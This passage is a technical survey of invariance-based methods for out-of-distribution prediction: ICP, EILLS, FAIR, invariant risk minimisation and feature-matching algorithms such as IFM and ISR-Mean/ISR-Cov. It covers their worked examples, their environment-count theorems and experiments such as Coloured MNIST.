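A and C do not satisfy this condition. X2 is correlated with Y's noise, but the joint regression gives X1 and X2 a weight of 1/2 each in both environments. It therefore has no penalty, and its squared error is half that of X1 alone, so EILLS wrongly selects X2 as well, however large γ is. Neither this condition nor the one ICP needs is weaker in every case. Fan and colleagues describe theirs as weaker, which is true of A and B, but ICP correctly returns X1 from A and C.

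According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), ICP with unlimited data returns only causes of Y but may miss some or all of them, while estimators like EILLS return every cause but may add other variables, such as effects of Y that no environment has disturbed.

In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), Gu and colleagues extend EILLS to nonlinear relations with an estimator called FAIR. If a rule correctly gives the average of Y for each value of its variables, its residual is uncorrelated with every function of those variables, not just with the variables themselves. FAIR therefore trains one neural network to predict Y while others search each environment for a function that correlates with the residual. They report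 that training by gradient descent works well in practice, but there is no guarantee that it finds the best solution. The guarantees for EILLS likewise apply only to the best solution, and finding it can require searching all the subsets.

### Why no shortcut works in every case

Gu and colleagues prove that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, not from these particular methods. In their yes-or-no version of the problem, the learner knows the exact variances and covariances in two environments and must decide whether any subset of the variables has the same non-zero regression weights in both.

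This question is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no method can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. Such a method would also make a large class of other problems solvable in polynomial time.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every clause. The three letters in a clause have eight combinations of true and false, seven of which satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one variable for each satisfying combination in each clause, plus one extra variable, so a puzzle with 100 clauses becomes a regression with 701 variables. They choose the covariances so that a subset is invariant only if it contains the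 extra variable and exactly one combination from each clause, with no contradictions between them. Finding an invariant subset is therefore equivalent to solving the puzzle.

The theorem is for two environments, the smallest number for which the question makes sense. Adding environments does not help in the worst case, since a third environment could simply repeat the second. The problem also remains hard under several conditions that might be expected to make it easier:

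- The identification condition holds.
- The residual must have the same distribution in both environments, as in ICP.
- Each variable is correlated with only a few others.
- The learner needs only a close approximation to an invariant rule.

Two environments can therefore contain enough information to identify the causes even though no fast method can be relied on to find them. This hardness result concerns the worst case, though, and real datasets may be much easier than regressions built from logic problems. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid searching through subsets by learning features directly, but their guarantee requires many more environments.

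### Searching only small subsets

Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method, invariance-guided regularisation, which examines only subsets of at most k variables. For each variable, the method finds the most stable of the subsets that include it. The variable's instability score measures how much that subset's best predictions still vary between environments, and is zero if the subset is perfectly stable. The method then fits a regression to the pooled data, penalising each variable's weight in proportion to its score. With 100 variables and k = 2, it examines only 5,050 subsets.

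In the three-variable example with A and B and k = 1, the score is 0 for X1 and 1/3 for X2. The strength of the penalty, again called γ, now controls a gradual compromise between ERM and the causal rule. (The values below use half the average squared error, as in the method's formula.)

| γ | Rule | Average squared error in A and B | Squared error if X2's noise has variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
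| 0 | 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2 | 0.71 | 8.7 |
| 1.5 | 6/7 X1 + 1/7 X2 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| 3 or more | X1 | 1 | 1 |

The identification condition alone no longer guarantees that the method finds the causes. Every cause must also belong to some stable subset of at most k variables. Suppose that W and Z both cause Y, and that the correlation between W and Z differs between environments. A regression of Y on W alone picks up part of Z's effect, and the size of that part depends on the correlation. With k = 1, W therefore looks unstable, and the method penalises a true cause. Setting k = 2 solves this problem. The extra condition always holds if k is at least the number of causes, but if there are many causes, the search again becomes too long.

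The researchers tried the method with k = 2 on two kinds of real data, measuring how well it predicted rather than whether it found causes. For share prices, they trained it on two periods of 100 days and tested it on four later periods. In the worst of these periods, it explained on average 13% of the variation in one property company's share price movements and 5% in another's. Four competing methods beat a constant prediction in only one of eight comparisons. For each of four climate variables, the method had the lowest error, but only 2% to 4% below that of the lasso, a standard regression method that ignores environments. Broader comparisons are needed to tell whether causal predictors transfer better in general.

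In both applications, the researchers used data from another period to choose γ, so the method needed three environments in practice, although it trained on only two.

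## Invariant risk minimisation and its need for more environments than spurious dimensions

ICP and EILLS choose among variables that have already been measured. In a photograph, those variables are pixels, and no subset of pixels represents the shape of a cow. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore learns features from the raw input and tests them for invariance. But a learner can combine the inputs into features in infinitely many ways, and with only a few environments, some combinations that contain spurious information will pass the test. Ruling them out can take more environments than choosing among fixed variables.

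### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits the predictor into a feature map Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The learner minimises the total error over the training environments, subject to the constraint that w must be the best classifier for those features in each environment on its own.

For squared error and the log loss common in classification, this constraint means that the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment. IRM therefore allows the size of Y's noise to vary between environments, while ICP does not.

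In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, IRM finds the cause from environments A and B. Take a feature aX1 + bX2. The best multiplier for it is 1 when its variance equals its covariance with Y, which gives one equation per environment:

- in A, a² + 2ab + 3b² = a + 2b
- in B, a² + 2ab + 6b² = a + 2b

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 3b² = 0, so b is zero and X1 is the only useful feature.

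Other pairs of environments are less helpful. Let environment D be the same as A except that X1 has variance 4 and the noise of X2 has variance 2. ICP identifies X1 as the cause from A and D, because the relation to Y changes for every other subset. But the best multiplier for the feature 0.26 X1 + 0.60 X2 is 1 in both environments, so this feature also passes IRM's test.

| Rule | Squared error in A | Squared error in D | Squared error in A if X2's noise had variance 100 |
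|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERM: 0.60 X1 + 0.40 X2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 16.4 |
| IRM: 0.26 X1 + 0.60 X2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 36.2 |

IRM selects the last rule because its total error is lower than that of the rule using X1 alone. The selected rule relies on X2 even more than ERM does, and it does worse than ERM when X2 becomes very noisy. Adding B as a third environment eliminates this rule.

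### From a constraint to a penalty

Checking the constraint requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment, and Φ changes throughout training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They first get rid of w. Doubling the features and halving w leaves the predictions unchanged, so the learner can fix w at 1 and let Φ produce the prediction directly. It then minimises

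total error + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the penalty, multiply all the predictions by a number w, take the derivative of each environment's error with respect to w at w = 1, and add up the squares. A derivative of zero means that rescaling the predictions would not improve them in that environment.

The pooled ERM rule for A and B is 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2. Multiplying its predictions by about 1.11 would reduce the error in A, and multiplying them by about 0.91 would reduce it in B. Neither derivative is zero, so the rule incurs a penalty. IRMv1 is the same as ERM when λ = 0, and as λ grows it approaches a version of IRM in which w can only be linear.

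### A count that grows with the size of the input

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear features, assuming that Y is a linear function of some invariant latent features plus noise. The learner sees a linear mixture of these features and spurious ones, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. The guarantee does not require Gaussian data or environments that come from particular kinds of intervention.

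Let d be the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the learned features, meaning the number of independent dimensions they keep. The theorem requires roughly d − r + d/r training environments. If features of rank r pass the test in all of them, they are also invariant in every other environment that shares the underlying structure. The training environments must also be in "linear general position", a condition that limits their redundancy and that almost all sets of environments meet. Each new environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions.

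With two inputs and one learned feature, the formula gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which agrees with the example in which A and D were not enough. With 20 inputs, it gives 12 environments for features of rank 10 and 39 for features of rank 1. Features of higher rank need fewer environments because they discard less of the input.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because they often succeeded with far fewer environments than it requires. In one set of simulations, they used 20 inputs, half of them causes of Y and half effects, with 1,000 samples from each of three environments. IRM estimated the weights of both causes and effects more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions of the task, including those with hidden common causes. ICP often rejected true causes, as expected from its conservative design.

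Rosenfeld and colleagues raise several objections to the theorem. It starts from the rank of the features but does not connect that rank to what the IRM objective would select. The number of environments also depends on the size of the input, so an image with many pixels would need a huge number even if only a few underlying factors varied. The theorem shows that this number is sufficient, but not that fewer would fail.

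### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM, Coloured MNIST, uses only two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST images of handwritten digits and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a classifier that recognised every digit could predict only 75% of the labels correctly.

Next they coloured each image red or green to match its final label, except in 20% of the images in the first environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does. A rule that used only colour would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

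| Method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in the test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

IRM loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy in training and gains about 50 in the test. Its accuracy comes close to that of the network that saw only grey images and so could not use colour. By the formula above, IRM should have had far too few environments to succeed. The images had 14 × 14 pixels and two colour channels, or 392 inputs, for which a single linear feature would need 783 environments. The formula does not strictly apply, because the network was nonlinear. The task is also much easier than the number of inputs suggests, because only one spurious feature, colour, varies, and it has only two values.

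The comparison gave IRM an advantage, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and ERM's settings arbitrarily. In real use, nobody would have labelled data from the test environment. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings, using squared error. IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ERM across those settings, but the IRM model with the best training objective had a notably higher test error than predicting zero for every image.

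IRM's performance also depends on how the learner optimises the objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that two ways of fitting IRM to the same variant of coloured digits gave test losses of 0.69 and 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an ideal predictor.

### Why the label noise matters

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, discuss a version of coloured digits without flipped labels, in which the shape of the digit completely determines the label. IRM does no better than ERM on that version.

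Their small example shows how this can happen. The invariant feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label. The spurious feature is also 0 or 1 in training and usually matches the label. Suppose a classifier gives the invariant feature weight 2 and the spurious feature weight 1, and predicts label 1 if the total is at least 1.5. It is right for every combination of zeros and ones, so its error is zero in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so it satisfies IRM's constraint when error means the share of wrong predictions. But if the spurious feature were −5 in a new environment, the classifier would predict label 0 for every input.

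Infinitely many training environments of this kind would not expose the problem, because the classifier makes no errors in any of them. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are like this, since annotators label the object itself and ignore the background. They propose a constraint on how much information the features carry, which pushes the learner to drop the redundant spurious feature. But they also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification if the invariant features can take values in new environments that were absent from the training data.

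### A spurious feature that passes the linear test

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that also persists no matter how many environments of a certain kind the learner has. They reduced each coloured digit to two bits, X1 for the digit and X2 for the colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 equals Y except in a fixed share α of cases, and X2 equals Y except in a share β that varies between environments.

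The linear version of IRM finds the predictor that uses the digit alone with the original shares (α = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 0.2), but not with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives its predictions when the digit indicates +1. All the signs are reversed when it indicates −1.

| Digit and colour | Prediction from the digit alone | Prediction of linear IRM | Average of Y at β = 0.2 | Average of Y at β = 0.25 |
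|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit +1, colour +1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| digit +1, colour −1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

When digit and colour disagree, the average of Y depends on the environment, so these predictions are not invariant in the original sense. A classifier that can use any function of the features would adjust them separately in each environment, but a linear classifier can only rescale them all together. The first row's predictions are slightly too large and the second row's too small, and these errors cancel exactly in the derivative used in the linear version.

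More environments do not help because both sides of the linear condition are straight-line functions of β, so if they agree at two values of β, they agree at all of them. The false solution therefore satisfies the condition in every environment. The learner selects it whenever it has the lowest training error, which it does as long as the average β in training is below about 0.28.

In a test environment with β = 0.9, the loss (half the average squared error) is 0.18 for the digit alone, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for linear IRM. For any given input, however, all three predictions have the same sign, so all three predictors choose the right class 90% of the time. ERM and linear IRM do worse only in how well the size of the prediction reflects the uncertainty.

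The failure was milder in practice than in theory. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digit images with these shares, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, but not worse. The gap between the two methods became clearer with a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

Sampling error can also make the digit-only predictor fail the strict constraint. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, this predictor passes the linear test in three environments. When they moved the shares by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might, only the predictor that always predicts zero still met the strict constraint. A moderate penalty is less sensitive to such errors, but they know of no principled way to choose λ.

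### When two environments determine what is invariant

Kamath and colleagues prove that in the two-bit example, if IRM's classifiers are unrestricted, any two different environments with the same α are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across all environments with that α.

They extend this to any problem in which the input and label have finitely many possible values, provided that every probability is an analytic function of the parameters that distinguish the environments, so that its behaviour in one small region fixes its behaviour everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities could behave differently just outside the range seen in training.

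The count can be so low because finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and almost any pair of environments is enough to detect every grouping that is not truly invariant. With continuous features, by contrast, a learner can adjust the weights of a combination until it fits whichever environments are available, as 0.26 X1 + 0.60 X2 fitted A and D.

A learner that finds all the invariant predictors must still choose one. Kamath and colleagues give another example, in which two predictors are invariant but the error of one varies between environments. If that predictor is more accurate than the other in every training environment, IRM selects it, even though the other has a lower worst-case error.

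### More environments than spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a count for continuous features that does not depend on the number of pixels. They assume the following model:

- The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean y × μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The spurious features z_e are Gaussian with mean y × μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which change between environments.
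- The input is a function of z_c and z_e that loses no information, so the learner could in principle recover both.

Let d_e be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that, with linear features, a linear function and unlimited data, the best invariant predictor minimises the IRM objective if and only if E > d_e. With d_e environments or fewer, some features that contain spurious information satisfy the invariance constraint and give a lower training error, so IRM selects them.

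An example with two spurious dimensions and two environments shows why invariant risk minimisation needs more environments than spurious dimensions. If a Gaussian feature has mean +m in one class and −m in the other, with variance s² in both, the best weight for it is 2m/s². A spurious feature therefore looks invariant if its mean and variance change by the same factor between environments.

Suppose two spurious features have mean (1, 0) and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean (0, 1) and variance 2 in the second. The learner can combine them into a single feature with weights p = (1, 2)/√5.

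| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious mean μ_e | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Spurious variance σ_e² | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the combined feature | 1/√5 | 2/√5 |
| Variance of the combined feature | 1 | 2 |
| Best weight | 2/√5 | 2/√5 |

The combined feature contains only spurious information, but the same classifier is optimal for it in both environments. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The invariant feature alone predicts 84% of the labels correctly. Adding the combined feature raises this to 86% in the first environment and 88% in the second, so IRM adds it. If the link between the spurious features and the label were reversed, accuracy would fall to 77% in the first and 69% in the second.

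Now add a third environment with spurious mean (1, 1) and variance 1. For the best weight to be the same everywhere, the mean of the combined feature must be some constant k times the variance in each environment:

- from the first environment, p1 = k
- from the second, p2 = 2k
- from the third, p1 + p2 = k

The first two equations give p1 + p2 = 3k, so the third can hold only if k = 0. Then p = 0, so no purely spurious feature with a non-zero weight passes.

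The same counting argument holds in general. The weights p have d_e entries and each environment imposes one equation, so a solution always exists when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. With fewer environments, more spurious dimensions can pass the invariance test. The number is d_e + 1 − E, which is 91 for 100 spurious dimensions and 10 environments.

### The case of exactly one more

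The worked example covered only purely spurious combinations. A feature can also mix invariant and spurious information, and with exactly d_e + 1 environments such a mixture may still satisfy the invariance constraint. Take one spurious dimension and two environments, with spurious means 0.75 and 1.75 and variances 1 and 2, and let the invariant feature have mean 1.25 and variance 1 in both. The sum of the invariant and spurious features then has mean 2 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second, so its best weight is 2 in both environments.

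With equally common classes, the sum predicts 92% and 96% of the labels correctly, compared with 89% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM would select the sum even though E > d_e. Small changes to the example's numbers would alter the weights in the mixture without eliminating it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such cases in their proof by assuming a condition on the variances, which they describe as mild. But the condition can never hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. It can hold with d_e + 2 or more, so their argument supports a requirement of d_e + 2. The difference of one hardly matters in practice and doesn't affect their main conclusion that the required number of environments grows in step with the number of spurious dimensions.

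In their simulation, the threshold fell where they predicted. The data had three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 72%, and the spurious ones almost 100% as long as their link to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM and failed badly when the researchers reversed that link. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor. IRM succeeded in some runs with six, and the researchers suspect this is because the false solution is then a single point that the optimiser can easily miss. The same might explain why mixtures did not cause failures at seven. IRM was also unstable in this simulation and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

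For the same dimensions, the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives 9 − 3 + 9/3 = 9 environments, even if the input has no superfluous dimensions. The newer count is lower, but Rosenfeld and colleagues still think a real dataset is unlikely to have that many environments. In images, they expect far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, and fewer environments than either kind of dimension.

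If the number of environments E is no greater than the number of spurious dimensions d_e, and the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses no invariant features can satisfy IRM's constraint and outperform the best invariant predictor in training. In simulations with a spurious variance of 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this remained possible until E reached about d_e − d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant dimensions.

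### Nonlinear features

With nonlinear features, each added environment no longer removes one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for the penalised objective by constructing a predictor that appears invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

They draw a ball around each class's spurious mean in each training environment, making the balls large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. The feature map outputs only the invariant features inside the balls. Outside them, it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier gives these the weights that ERM would.

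This works because Gaussian data in many dimensions stay at a predictable distance from their mean. With 100 spurious dimensions and variance 1, a typical point lies about 10 units from its mean. If the balls have a radius of about 14, at most 4 in a million training points fall outside all of them. That share shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, and the penalty shrinks roughly as the square of the share. On the few points outside the balls, the predictor uses more information than the invariant one, so its training error can be slightly lower. A learner would need an enormous sample to distinguish the two predictors.

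In a new environment whose spurious mean is far from all the balls, nearly every point falls outside them. With 10 training environments and a distance of at least 44 units from every centre, the theorem guarantees that the predictor matches ERM on at least 99.95% of the new data. If the ERM weights work reasonably well in each training environment, and the new environment also reverses the link between spurious features and label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong almost every time. But an exact reversal of one training environment would not cause this failure, because each ball has a mirror image for the other class.

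More environments add more balls, but this solves the problem only if the balls cover nearly every environment that might arise. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM could be expected to do just as well in that case.

The theorem proves that a deceptive predictor exists, but not that training finds it. A neural network would have to learn to switch at the edge of the training data, and the theorem does not show whether gradient descent tends to produce such a switch. Kamath and colleagues also observe that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the feature map memorise them. The coloured-digit environments do overlap, since all four combinations of colour and label occur in both training environments.

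Both theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues extend, sometimes under extra conditions, to several related objectives, including one that penalises differences in error between environments, but they do not cover every learner. In the worked example, the combined spurious feature has a positive-class mean of 1/√5 in one environment and 2/√5 in the other, while the distribution of the invariant feature does not change. IRM does not use this difference, because it compares only how the label depends on the features. Algorithms that also compare feature distributions can work with far fewer environments under a similar model.

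## Matching feature distributions to need fewer environments

IRM accepts a feature if the best way to predict the label from it is the same in every environment. Distribution matching instead accepts a feature if its distribution given the label is the same in every environment. For example, it accepts shape only if cows have the same distribution of shapes in every country's pictures, and camels do too.

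In the earlier example with two spurious dimensions and two environments, IRM accepted a purely spurious combination of features. Matching rejects that combination because its mean among positive examples differs between the environments.

If the classes occur in the same proportions in every environment, Bayes' rule implies that any feature that passes the matching test also passes IRM's. Matching is then the stricter test, so each environment rules out more features. If the proportions differ, a feature can pass the matching test and fail IRM's. For example, a disease may cause a symptom equally often in two hospitals, but a patient with the symptom is more likely to have the disease in the hospital where the disease is more common.

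Practitioners were already matching feature distributions across environments without a theory of when this works. CORAL (correlation alignment), for example, trains a neural network whose features have similar means and covariances in every environment. Chen and colleagues wanted to justify such methods because existing error bounds were too loose to explain the algorithms' success.

### Discarding spurious dimensions in rounds

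Their model resembles the Gaussian one of Rosenfeld and colleagues. It has r invariant dimensions and d_s spurious ones, and the learner receives d = r + d_s linear mixtures of them. The aim is to find r combinations of the inputs whose covariance matrix, given the label, is the same in every environment.

Matching all the environments at once appears to require many of them. The r combinations have r × d unknown weights, and each environment supplies r × r equations, one for each entry of the covariance matrix. A rough count therefore suggests that the learner needs more than d/r environments, so at least 12 for 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions. With a single invariant dimension, it would need more environments than inputs.

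Chen and colleagues' algorithm, iterative feature matching (IFM), gets by with fewer because it doesn't look for the final answer in one step:

1. Split the environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of combinations whose covariances given the label match, and discard the other dimensions.
3. Do the same to the remaining dimensions with the next group, and continue until only r are left.
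4. Fit an ordinary classifier to these r features, using the data from all environments.

The same counting explains why each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. Suppose 32 spurious dimensions remain and a projection keeps k of them. The projection has 32 × k weights and must satisfy k × k equations per environment, so it can match about 32/k environments. That is 32 environments for k = 1 but only two for k = 16. A small group of environments is therefore enough to rule out every projection that keeps more than half of the spurious dimensions. In the next round, 16 dimensions remain and the target is 8, so the ratio is again two and a group of similar size is enough. The number of spurious dimensions falls from 32 to 16, 8, 4 and 2, and a last group of three environments removes the final two.

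The invariant dimensions survive every round because they always match and the algorithm keeps as many dimensions as it can. Each round needs new environments because the remaining dimensions already match across the previous group, so testing them there again would remove nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove that IFM finds the best invariant predictor after a number of rounds proportional to log d_s, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d_s grows. They summarise this as O(log d_s) environments. But this summary omits further logarithmic factors in the number of environments per round. These factors grow in the later rounds, so the proof supports a total closer to the square of log d_s. The theorem shows that the requirement grows slowly, but it doesn't specify the constants, so a researcher with 32 spurious dimensions can't use it to work out whether 15 environments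 are enough.

### The assumption behind the logarithm

The result depends on random variation in the spurious covariances. In each environment, the covariance matrix of the spurious features is the sum of an arbitrary matrix, which an adversary may choose, and a random matrix GGᵀ, where G is a d_s × d_s matrix of independent standard normal entries. The random part makes it very unlikely that many spurious combinations match by coincidence. It is substantial, adding d_s on average to the variance of every spurious feature.

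Chen and colleagues also prove that ERM and IRM can fail under this extra structure when the number of environments E is at most d_s, so the structure does not make the problem easy for every method.

For IRM, they look for a purely spurious feature with weights u that has the same best classifier in every environment. It is enough that the feature's variance equals its mean in the positive class:

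uᵀΣ_e u = uᵀμ_e

where μ_e and Σ_e are the mean and covariance of the spurious features in environment e. The solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. The trivial solution u = 0 satisfies all the equations. In general, however, d_s such ellipsoids in d_s dimensions meet in an even number of points, so there must be at least one more. In the earlier example, the ellipsoids are two circles, which meet at the origin and at (1/5, 2/5), the direction of the combination that fooled IRM. The argument holds for any covariances as long as the spurious means are linearly independent, so randomness in the covariances does not help IRM. The theorem establishes that a deceptive feature exists. IRM prefers it only if it predicts the training labels better than the invariant features do.

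Suppose that, under ERM, the invariant features contribute a to the average score of a positive example and the spurious features contribute b. If the spurious means change sign in a new environment, the average score becomes a − b. A classifier that is accurate enough in every training environment must have b larger than a, so it will be wrong at least half the time in the new environment. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM would normally reach this accuracy because spurious features usually far outnumber invariant ones.

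### Recovering the invariant subspace directly

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) also compares distributions given the label, but replaces the search for a matching projection with standard linear algebra. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, uses only class means. It computes the mean of the positive examples in each environment and finds the directions in which these means differ. Since the invariant features have the same mean in every environment, all the differences come from spurious features. The algorithm removes those directions and fits an ordinary classifier to the rest.

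To see this at work, take one invariant feature c and two spurious features s1 and s2. The learner sees three mixtures of them:

- x1 = c + s1
- x2 = s1 + s2
- x3 = s2

The invariant feature is therefore x1 − x2 + x3, but the learner is not given this combination. Let c have mean 1 and variance 1 among positive examples, and use the three environments from the IRM example.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
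|---|---|---|---|
| Means of s1 and s2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Variance of each spurious feature | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Means of x1, x2 and x3 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Difference from environment 1 | – | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

A combination with weights p1, p2 and p3 has the same mean in environments 1 and 2 if −p1 + p3 = 0. The weights (1, −1, 1) satisfy this, but so do (0, 1, 0), which give the purely spurious feature s1 + s2. Environment 3 adds the equation p2 + p3 = 0. The only solution left, up to scale, is (1, −1, 1), which recovers c.

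Each environment after the first reveals at most one new spurious direction, so ISR-Mean needs d_s + 1 environments to find all d_s of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the same threshold for IRM, but ISR-Mean requires no condition on the variances. It also avoids IRM's difficult optimisation, which can get stuck in a poor solution.

More classes can reduce the number of environments needed. If the spurious means of k classes vary independently, each environment after the first reveals up to k directions, so d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, with d_s/k rounded up. The two-class model still needs d_s + 1, because the means of the negative class mirror those of the positive class. Wang and colleagues also give a version for regression, which uses the overall mean of each environment and needs d_s + 1 as well.

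### Two environments from covariances

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, subtracts the covariance matrix of the positive examples in one environment from that in another. In the example, environment 2 minus environment 1 gives:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The contribution of c is the same in both environments and cancels. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1, 1) gives zero, and no other direction has this property. Two environments are therefore enough to recover c, and would be enough even with 100 spurious dimensions. The difference between two covariance matrices can reveal all d_s spurious dimensions at once, whereas the difference between two means can reveal only one because it is a single vector.

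IFM also uses covariances, but it needs more than two environments because it imposes a weaker condition on each feature. Suppose that s1 and s2 are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in another. Their sum has variance 5 in both, so it passes the matching test. It would fail if a third environment were added in which both variances are 1, since the sum's variance there is 2. ISR-Cov can reject the sum with only the first two environments because it also checks whether the sum's covariance with each input matches across environments. The covariance of s1 + s2 with s1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

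Chen and colleagues had already described, in an appendix, a two-environment algorithm based on the same subtraction. They call it "extremely brittle" and say it depends on their data model and does not extend to other settings, whereas matching can be applied to neural networks and realistic data.

The subtraction works only if the covariance between invariant and spurious features, given the label, stays the same across environments. If large cows stand on grass more often in one country than in another, the algorithm will treat size as partly spurious, even if cows have the same distribution of sizes in both countries and a matching test applied to size alone would accept it.

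With finite data, sampling error turns the exact zeros into small numbers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ISR-Cov unreliable when the spurious variances in the two environments are similar, and in their experiments they combine the results from several pairs of environments. Both of their algorithms need the number of spurious dimensions as an input, just as IFM needs the number of invariant ones. Nobody knows either number for real data, so when Wang and colleagues apply ISR-Cov to the features of trained networks, they have to choose the number of spurious dimensions by tuning.

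### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues used benchmarks published by IRM's developers, with five invariant and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment. They varied the number of environments from 2 to 10 and compared each method with an oracle, the best invariant predictor. They shuffled the spurious features in the test environments so they no longer predicted the label.

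On the benchmark closest to their model, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as the theorem predicts, while IRM needed more. The spurious variances in this benchmark are the same in every environment, which violates ISR-Cov's assumption. The researchers therefore made a version in which the variances differ, and ISR-Cov matched the oracle there with two environments.

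Experiments with several classes also matched the predicted number of environments. With five spurious dimensions and three classes, the multi-class algorithm reached the lowest possible error with about three environments, and with more than five classes it needed only two. In the regression test with three spurious dimensions, four environments were enough. When there were at least as many spurious dimensions as invariant ones, the regression algorithm sometimes fell slightly short of the oracle at the predicted number of environments.

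Wang and colleagues also applied their methods to images. In one task, each of the ten digits usually had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. Applying the multi-class algorithm to the features of an ERM network raised its average accuracy from 58% to 79%, and that of an IRM network from 74% to 82%. These results are still far below the 99% that a network can reach without the spurious correlation, even though the algorithm received the colour of every training image as its environment label. In a second task, the networks had to estimate how far an item of clothing was rotated, with colour as the spurious feature. The regression algorithm reduced ERM's average error only from 0.262 to 0.247, compared with 0.112 for an oracle.

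Chen and colleagues tested IFM on Gaussian data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, 1,000 samples per environment and between 3 and 15 environments. A classifier using only the invariant features could reach about 96% accuracy. IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, followed by CORAL, and both needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. Every test had fewer environments than spurious dimensions (E < d_s), so the theorems would lead one to expect the poor results of ERM and IRM.

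For the second experiment, the researchers added a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits and divided the images among 12 environments. In training, each digit has its own average noise pattern, which is the same in every environment, while the covariance of the noise changes between environments. In the test, the noise is unrelated to the digit. IFM is unsuitable here because it selects features without using a prediction loss and would not find those that distinguish the digits. The researchers therefore tested variants of CORAL that match distributions at every layer of the network, so that the layers serve as IFM's rounds. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for two three-layer networks.

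| Method | Layers narrow from 128 to 50 to 24 units | All layers have 24 units |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| CORAL, matching the last layer only | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| CORAL, a separate group of environments for each layer | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 77.9 | 70.4 |

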